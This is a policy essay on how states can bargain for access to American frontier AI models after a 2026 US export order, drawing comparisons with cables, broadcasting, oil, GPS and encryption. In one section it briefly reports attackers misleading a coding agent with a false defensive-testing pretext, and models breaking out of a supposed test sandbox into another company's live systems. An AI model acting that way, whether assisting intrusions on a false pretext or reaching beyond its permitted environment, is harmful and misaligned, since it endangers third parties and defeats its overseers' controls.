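When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a site for up to five gigawatts of data centres, built by G42, an Emirati AI company. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia joined the site's first large project, Stargate UAE. In return, the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to align their security rules with American ones to keep chips from leaking to third countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a figure of about $148 billion for Emirati AI investment at home and abroad since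 early 2024. They add that the Emirates also had to accept limits on cooperation with China as part of the deal. G42 had already begun removing Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

The chips reached the Emirates more slowly than the announcements suggested. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary plan for 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, four-fifths of them for American companies operating in the Emirates and one-fifth for G42. Licences under the new deal came only in the autumn. According to press accounts, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had wanted the Emirati investments in America settled first. In November, Microsoft said it already had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, in the country and permission for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Later that month, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent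 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of its reported yearly share, subject to security and reporting requirements.

Saudi Arabia's state-backed company, Humain, received the same allowance on the same day, under similar conditions. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it plans more than $100 billion of investment and 2,200 megawatts of data centres. The Saudi government had just raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion, though such totals usually include much business that would have happened anyway.

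This money may have changed American conduct. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have capped chip sales to both countries, which now have licences for large shipments. But the Trump administration dropped that rule for everyone and wants American technology to spread, so part of the change would have happened without the investments. The delay in 2025 is better evidence that they mattered. If Lutnick was holding back licences until the money was firm, the two sides were exchanging one for the other. The same evidence suggests that Washington had the stronger bargaining position.

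The Gulf states gave up part of their outside option when they accepted limits on Chinese technology. They kept another source of leverage, because they will pay the promised money over many years and can slow the payments. China and Japan had no similar leverage over the cable companies after signing away their landing rights for decades.

None of this gave states secure access to models. Microsoft's Emirati data centres offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Emirati customers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

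### Large markets and joint purchases

A government can also threaten to cut a company off from customers in its country, as China did with Star TV. In the clearest AI case, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Four weeks later the service returned with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI had not offered these before and was unlikely to add them that month on its own. But the demands were easy to meet, and Italian users lost access to the service for those four weeks.

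The EU has similar power on a larger scale through its AI Act, which lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the act, while Meta refused. A company can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a new model that could handle images, blaming the unpredictable regulatory environment.

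India has even more potential users, but they spend little. In late 2025 OpenAI gave Indians a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, and Google gave customers of the telephone company Jio eighteen free months of its paid Gemini service. The companies made these offers because they were competing with each other, and the Indian state did nothing to get them. In June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, lost one of its largest markets, but China did not change its position on the border. Once a government has imposed a ban, it has little left to bargain with unless it is willing to lift the ban.

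Access to a foreign market influences companies more easily than it influences their governments. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes withdrawing unattractive to them. They add that the June order overrode that commercial interest. Anthropic would have gained nothing by telling the Commerce Department how much it valued its European customers. Many companies lobby, but a foreign government that relies on them has to hope that their interests match its own.

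Public purchasing is a narrower instrument. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with a four-level certificate. According to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026), the certificate would determine which cloud services public bodies may buy. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* objects that the Act could cut Europe off from the best American AI in the sensitive fields where it matters most. The harm to European hospitals and ministries would be real and immediate, while each American supplier would lose only some of its customers.

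American pressure may already have weakened the EU's tech sovereignty package. Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* (2026) says the EU toned down a "Buy European" requirement to avoid more tension with Washington, although lawmakers can still strengthen the text. Many of the package's provisions are due to take effect only after Trump has left office, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

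Governments could buy together and ask for better terms. The EU has already promised a joint purchase, but it did not get much access in return. In a trade deal of August 2025 that capped most American tariffs at 15 per cent, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The United States promised only to "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once Europe had adopted suitable security rules.

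A threat to buy elsewhere also works only if there is another supplier. An opinion piece from the business school IMD criticises the EU for restricting Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese suppliers across 18 sectors without creating European alternatives. Europe has good security reasons to keep Huawei out of telephone networks, but each Chinese supplier it excludes makes American suppliers a little harder to replace. Reiners expects cheap Chinese open-weight models to tempt Europeans anyway.

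Canada may become Europe's first partner in bargaining jointly over AI. Reiners wrote in October 2026 that the EU and Canada were looking to join forces to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. Their needs are complementary, but neither is home to a supplier of leading chips. A joint purchase would probably help most with contract terms, such as how long a developer must keep an old model running.

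### What governments asked for after June 2026

On 16 June 2026, four days after the American order, G7 leaders meeting in Évian, France, discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)). The plan would let partners build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The next day the leaders promised closer cooperation on AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said both sides had an interest in people being able to use the best models safely (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026)).

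At lunch with the leaders, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, also proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada backed the idea, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported no binding outcome.

Lutnick's exemption for Mythos 5 on 26 June reused the phrase "trusted partners", applying it to American organisations. Commerce has since lifted the June order, and foreigners have had Fable 5 back since July, so Reiners overstated the case in October by writing that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. A June 2026 executive order also set up a standing government review of frontier models before release. Washington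 can now refuse a foreign customer earlier and with less publicity than it did in June.

The EU then sought guarantees of future access to chips and models through Pax Silica. Roberto Viola, its most senior digital official, went to Washington in late June to sign the declaration, and Reiners reports that these guarantees were his first request. He returned without any, even informal ones. France had held up Europe's entry over export controls and got an answer on them. By the time Viola asked about access, the EU had already decided to sign, so it had much less to withhold.

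Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 30 June 2026). An office or data centre in Vienna would leave the company under American law. Moving the company itself would mean sending its weights abroad, which Washington could forbid with another letter like the one in June.

Pax Silica has grown and become more demanding. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan as members, but not Canada. A wider group of 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity in June, and China launched its own AI cooperation organisation in July. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI camps, and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing."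 *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that only Kazakhstan was in both, and that its critical minerals help to explain why. The letter threatens a dependent state's simplest kind of leverage, the ability to turn to the other producer.

On 15 November ten countries signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration, which sets up five working groups and common definitions of sensitive technology. It creates no legal obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The signatories include South Korea, Japan, India, Britain, Qatar and the UAE, but not the EU or any of its member states. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported European concerns about vague definitions, risks to regulatory autonomy and the use of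 the term "superintelligence". Europe can still bargain with its signature, which this time it has not given before asking for something in return.

### Is the search for sovereignty self-defeating?

The fullest official case against every country owning its own computers, data and models comes from Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he calls that vision "backward and counterproductive". He argues that if forty governments each pay for a national cloud and a national model, they will produce forty weak copies in markets too small to support them, while American firms invent the next product and keep the profits. He would have countries specialise and trade with partners they trust. His example is 5G mobile networks, for which the United States bought radio equipment from allies and concentrated on the software and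 services above it.

Helberg's economic argument is largely right, as the lag of national models and clusters shows. But Helberg criticizes the United Nations and full duplication, while much of what European officials want is a fallback and a promise. The 5G example also supports the case for avoiding dependence. The United States bought from Nordic and Korean companies because it trusted their governments. It did not trust China's, so it paid rural telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment, and was willing to spend billions of dollars to avoid a dependence that another state might abuse.

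Reiners replies from the European side that Helberg never addresses why Europe wants technological sovereignty, and that Washington could weaken that wish by guaranteeing access. Woodward and Rogoyski offer a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after ending this in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. This supports Reiners only in part, because it suggests that some allies will build an alternative whatever Washington promises. A good guarantee might still persuade them to build a smaller one.

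### What a credible access guarantee would contain

A government's statement that allies will have access to the best models is worth little if it can suspend that access at short notice. A useful guarantee would need specific terms, which are easiest to judge against the events of June 2026.

| Term | What it would require | What it would have changed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Existing customers keep a model for a fixed period, say 90 days, after an order | Nothing, if officials could call the flaw an emergency |
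| Published criteria | The government says in advance which dangers justify a cutoff, and an allied institute checks the evidence | Britain's AI Security Institute could have tested the claim that the flaw was unusually dangerous |
| Equal treatment | An emergency halt covers Americans too | American organisations could not have got Mythos 5 back first |
| Escrow | A neutral party holds a copy of the weights for use in a cutoff | Customers could have switched to the copy |
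| Compensation | Customers can recover their losses | A company that lost work could have made a claim |

The emergency exception would decide most disputes. Washington will insist on one, and should have one, because a model that helps strangers break into power stations is dangerous. But the exception in the American launch promises of 1970 mattered more than the promises once the State Department alone could interpret that exception. A better exception would expire after two or three weeks unless a joint panel of American and allied testers agreed to extend it. Equal treatment would probably need an act of Congress, because export controls treat people differently by nationality.

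Software suppliers commonly deposit their source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights, the software that runs them and the safety filters. The agent would have to be outside American jurisdiction, or the American government could order it to withhold the deposit. But sending weights abroad is an export, so the American government would have to license the deposit first. Developers would resist too, because a thief who copied the model would have their most valuable product. They might accept an agent in an allied country that answers customers' queries by running the model on its own guarded machines, without ever handing it over. They might also deposit the previous model and keep the newest one at home.

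Nuclear fuel offers a precedent for a shared reserve of AI models. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that cannot get fuel through no technical fault of their own. A state that meets the agency's safeguards can buy it at the market price. The agency decides whether to sell, so the country that cut off the supply has no veto. Uranium keeps for decades, but an AI model held in reserve would need replacing every few months to be of much use.

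Compensation for a cutoff would be hard to collect. Commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier that stops because its government ordered it to, and the American government is hard to sue over the effects of its export controls. A fund that both governments paid into in advance would avoid this problem. It would have to be large to cover the losses of a bank or a hospital, but even a small one would make officials think about the cost before ordering a supplier to stop.

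No court could do much to enforce the whole arrangement. American judges would apply a statute, but a president can usually drop an agreement that Congress never approved. European judges could fine Anthropic, but they could not make it break American law. The World Trade Organization allows wide exceptions for national security, and its appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges.

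States without frontier AI developers can bargain if they hold something Washington or American companies want. The Dutch could promise American factories uninterrupted servicing of their ASML machines for as long as Washington kept its guarantee of access to frontier AI. If Washington broke the guarantee, they could delay some of the work, which would avoid the huge cost of stopping all of it. The American cable law of 1921 similarly tied landing licences to reciprocity. The Emirates are already close to such an arrangement, because they can slow a ten-year investment programme by a month or a year if the chip licences stop.

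## Where does the comparison with cables and broadcasting fail?

The American cable law of 1921 worked because a company that wanted American telegrams had to bring a cable ashore, and the President could refuse permission. An AI developer needs no landing place and can serve customers in Brazil from a data centre in Virginia, as long as they have an internet connection and can pay.

A government can still block a service or punish the developer, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023. China's treatment of Star TV is therefore a better guide to AI services than the quarrel over the Miami cable. But blocking a service is harder for the state than refusing a cable, because people may already be using the service, as Italians were using ChatGPT. Americans had never used the line that Washington refused.

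A service that needs no landing point abroad is also easier to withdraw than a cable. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening, lost access at 9:59 pm. The British cut Germany's Channel cables about as quickly in 1914, but they had to send a ship and be at war to do it.

Foreign territory may regain some value, because data centres need land and electricity, and Americans increasingly object to having them nearby. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months. If developers have to build abroad, host countries will again be able to refuse them sites, though a developer can usually choose among many hosts.

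### Users who can leave

A telegraph line was useful only if it reached the people its customers wanted to reach. This is why the German-Dutch company had to reach an agreement with the cartel, and why Marconi's refusal to exchange messages hurt his rivals. An AI model's usefulness depends less on who else uses it, since a good answer from one model is just as good if everyone else uses another. Reddy lists network effects among the things AI shares with the telegraph, which seems wrong about the models themselves but may be right about the software and habits that grow up around them.

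Traffic data from June 2026 give some evidence of how quickly users switch. They come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers query hundreds of models through one connection. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, uses them to compare AI developers' shares of traffic before and during the shutdown. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week it released Fable 5 to 17.6 per cent in the last full week of June. Over the same period, the share of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from nothing to 6.7 per cent.

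These numbers probably overstate how easily most organisations could switch. People choose OpenRouter because they want to be able to change models, while a hospital, for example, would have to test a replacement first. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable's price, so it would have gained users anyway. Anthropic's share was 19.1 per cent before Fable came out, so it fell only 1.5 points below that level.

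Easy switching strengthens one lesson from the cables: a threat to leave works when the alternative already exists. Japan got lower rates because it could already use the Russian land lines. But in June the loss of customers hurt Anthropic, which had opposed the order, rather than the Commerce Department, which had issued it.

It is harder to switch chips than models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) gives the example of NeMo, Nvidia's software for building models. Anyone can get it free, but commercial use requires a licence that starts at $4,500 a year per chip. If a national programme trains its engineers on NeMo, the skills they acquire are partly tied to Nvidia.

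### A file that anyone can copy

The lesson that a state without its own network remains dependent on the network's owner is weaker for AI models with published weights. Anyone with enough storage can copy the weights, and the developer cannot take them back. The Eastern company's cable to Bombay could not be copied this way, so a competitor had to buy copper, hire a ship and find landing places.

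The copies are also fairly good. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. By comparison, the Dutch waited 24 years after the British censorship for their wireless link to Java.

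GLM-5.2's lag behind the leading models is that of a Chinese company with its own staff, chips and experience, and a European team starting now would probably be much further behind. This weakens a conclusion that some Europeans drew in June, which Barczentewicz describes in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*. They reasoned that if GLM-5.2 is only five or six months behind, Europe could build its own AI even if that meant losing access to the best foreign models for a while. Barczentewicz calls this tempting and grants that there is truth in it, but the lag is also no guide to next year if Beijing stops the releases.

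Copying creates the opposite problem for a government that wants to keep a foreign model out. The Soviet Union could jam a radio station, but it could not have jammed a file that people already had at home. Such a government would probably have to go after the businesses that the service depends on, as Britain did in 1967 with Radio Caroline's supporting businesses on land. A model the size of Kimi K3 depends on the few cloud companies with enough chips to run it. Going after them would not stop people from running smaller models on an office computer.

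### Equipment that ages quickly

Britain and France reused Germany's Atlantic cables during the First World War, when the oldest was 17 years old. Modern cables last about as long. TeleGeography's *Is the Lifespan of a Submarine Cable Really 25 Years?* finds that cables retired since 2010 had been in service for roughly 12 to 25 years. It also notes that owners sometimes keep an uneconomic cable running for national security.

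AI hardware has a shorter life than cables, though people disagree about how short. The big cloud companies write off their chips over five or six years. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that the chips lose their economic value in about three, compared with 40 to 45 years for steel mills and railway track. But Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that Nvidia's H100 has kept nearly 80 per cent of its original value after four years. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own, according to the National Law Review. High resale prices partly reflect a shortage, so they could fall quickly if supply caught up.

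Even on the optimistic view, a national computing centre has a much shorter life than a national cable, and it loses its ability to train leading models even sooner, as calculated earlier for a fixed cluster. Buying equipment once is therefore a less convincing way to secure independence, and there is more reason to keep skilled people, who were what Germany had left at Nordenham after it lost its cables.

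AI systems are replaced much sooner than cables were, which also changes the bargaining. China and Japan signed away their landing rights for decades and regretted it. A government that buys AI services can renegotiate every year or two, so it has many more chances to correct a bad deal. The supplier's government also has more chances to change the terms. A country that owned a cable needed its maker again only for repairs, but a country that owns a data centre will need a new American export licence for each generation of chips.

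### A service that may itself be dangerous

A telegraph cable could transmit an order to attack but could not carry out the attack, whereas a frontier model can do some of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. The group had told the model that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and nobody outside the company has verified the account. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its own models, running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI thought was an isolated test, had broken into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

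A producer state can therefore have a serious reason, unrelated to bargaining, to restrict a model. This weakens any inference from the telegraph that a government cutting others off must want something from them. It also limits what a dependent state can reasonably ask for. Washington could trade a landing licence for a monopoly in Brazil without endangering anyone, but it should not trade away its ability to stop a model that helps people attack power stations.

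Radio offers a partial precedent, because stations can endanger each other's users. Britain's 1967 ban on pirate radio addressed a real safety concern but went far beyond it. The American order of June 2026 has a similar weakness, because it sorted people by nationality, although the hackers of 2025 had got in through ordinary commercial accounts by lying about their purpose.

Allies also have a safety reason to want access to frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a country can lose the best models for defending its networks while attackers keep using ordinary commercial accounts or open-weight models whose safeguards they have removed. This problem had no equivalent in 1899, when nobody needed the British cable to defend themselves against it.

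### Oil, satellites and encryption

Yew and colleagues compare AI to oil, which might fit better than the telegraph. In the first half of the twentieth century, concessions gave Western companies exclusive rights to oil fields in the Middle East, and the companies presented themselves as partners in building modern nations. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership. The Iraq Petroleum Company was mostly British, French and American, and the historian Havrelock writes that only the location of the oil was Iraqi. Yew and colleagues find the same language in Nvidia's "sovereign AI" projects and in American companies' European "sovereign clouds", which France's digital minister has called "sovereignty-washing".

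If AI follows the same path as oil, states will first win formal ownership and then find that they still depend on foreigners. Many oil-producing states nationalised their industries, but their engineers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while research and design stayed abroad. A data centre that a ministry owns and an American company runs could leave a state similarly dependent. Yew and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much technical skill a project transfers.

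The comparison with oil is much weaker on leverage. As its proposers admit, oil companies came for a resource that the host country could refuse to sell, whereas AI companies come to sell. Most states without frontier developers are more like the countries that imported oil during the 1973 crisis, many of which responded by agreeing to hold emergency stocks. Storing downloaded model weights and the machines to run them is a rather similar precaution.

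Satellite navigation is a closer match for the politics between allies. Europe built Galileo as a substitute for GPS, Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that the possibility of being denied GPS was enough to motivate these projects, because assurances between governments are never fully credible. Four days after the June order, Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that it had confirmed some of Europe's worst fears, which sounds like the same motive.

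So if AI follows GPS, allies will duplicate the service whatever Washington promises. But Galileo's first services started only in December 2016, and Europe could wait because a position accurate to a few metres is as useful now as it was in 2000. A European model that matched Fable 5 in sixteen years would be obsolete by then. Navigation receivers can also combine signals from several systems, so Galileo improved everyone's service even when nobody was denying access to GPS, whereas a second-rate national model adds much less to what users already have.

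Encryption is the best precedent for those who expect controls on AI to fail. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, so American companies sold web browsers with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a network of ordinary computers to try them all within days. The mathematics was in published papers, programmers abroad wrote their own software, and American companies complained of lost sales. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

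Open weights resemble encryption software because both are easy to copy. Fable 5 is different because its weights never left Anthropic's control, and a foreigner who reads every published paper on AI still lacks the chips to train a rival. Woodward and Rogoyski add that even controls that eventually fail do so slowly, and that a state shut out for months or years suffers real harm in the meantime. I find this persuasive, because foreign customers spent most of the 1990s with weak encryption and the eventual collapse of the controls came too late to help them.

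### Too few cases, and too much war

Suppose that six things affect whether a state can change a foreign controller's conduct: a large market, another route, technical skill, a strong navy, a short contract, and legal power over the company. If each is simply present or absent, there are 64 combinations (2⁶). The history of cables, radio, broadcasting and satellites includes perhaps two dozen cases, and several share the same combination. These cases are not enough to work out the separate weight of each factor.

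The cases people remember are also a biased selection. An official looking for a precedent will find Ariane long before Europa II, the rocket that failed on its only flight. The Zimmermann telegram is famous because the interception worked. The failed Dutch attempts to lay their own cables between 1858 and 1870 are known mainly to specialists. Counting only famous programmes would make building one's own system look more likely to succeed than it was.

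War and naval power also weaken the comparison. The Royal Navy made Britain's cable network much more useful as a weapon than its length suggests. Woodrow Wilson sent destroyers to Miami, and Japan became bolder with Great Northern just after defeating Russia. The US Navy was already running American Marconi's stations when General Electric formed RCA. A modern government cannot repeat these successes just by copying the licensing rules. The Berlin radio treaty, the Intelsat talks and China's dealings with Star TV involved no such force, so they are more reliable evidence of what bargaining alone can do.

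Comparing one state at different times helps a little, since its coastline and its opponent stay the same. China could not remove the Danish poles at Woosung in 1873 but got them ten years later, after it had begun building its own telegraph. Even in that case, several things had changed at once. The evidence on AI is thinner still, consisting of one shutdown that lasted 18 days and affected allies in peacetime. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case.

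### Does telephone history warn against national systems?

Jelinek, in *From Past to Future*, draws almost the opposite lesson from telecommunications. His book has the same title as Helberg's essay, *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. For most of the twentieth century, he writes, national monopolies ran the telephones, and governments protected them because they thought only a monopoly could recover the cost of a network. Five monopolies, in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan, dominated research and exports. ITU rules supported the arrangement. Officials set prices, and profits on long-distance calls subsidised local ones. When governments broke up the monopolies from the 1980s onwards, private investment surged and common technical standards spread. Jelinek fears that pursuing digital sovereignty will bring back closed national systems.

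He is right that protected monopolies were often slow and expensive. But most of the damage he describes fell on poorer countries, which could not build their own industries because the five incumbents kept the expertise to themselves. These countries suffered more from other countries' silos than from their own, which seems to me an argument for building some capacity at home, at least in countries that can afford it.

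Jelinek's best example supports this reading. China had fewer than two million telephones in 1978. It paid for Western equipment with development-bank loans, made foreign suppliers set up joint ventures and hand over technology, and let several Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE, compete. It later led in mobile networks. Jelinek accepts that a poor country often needs a period of protection, and in *AI reshapes race for digital sovereignty* (2025), a China Daily article, he favours building capacity "without resorting to protectionism and coercion". Forced technology transfer is hard to reconcile with that position. He wrote the article as a senior fellow at a Beijing think tank, which may help explain why he treats China's dominance in open-source AI as a relatively benign prospect.

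Other writers reject the premise that fragmentation is always bad. Robbins (2026), a philosopher, argues that today's unified internet mostly benefits a few large companies that collect personal data, so states should accept some fragmentation to protect their citizens. His argument concerns advertising and privacy, and it applies to AI only where a foreign service collects sensitive queries. In *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, Bria (2026) advocates the EuroStack, a plan for European digital infrastructure, and wants Europe to build jointly with poorer countries and treat AI, data and compute as public goods. Countries would then not each have to build everything separately, but the chips would still need funding.

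The warning about silos applies most strongly to policies that shut out foreign services. Barczentewicz (2026), in *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, makes this narrower case against the European Union's plans for cloud and AI services because he thinks the gap between the best systems and the next best is widening. Epoch AI's four-month average suggests a smaller gap than he implies, but losing the best models would still disadvantage European users every day, whereas a fallback costs money but takes nothing away from them. In telephones, China managed to combine foreign access with domestic production, cutting import tariffs on foreign equipment in the same years that it was building up its own manufacturers.
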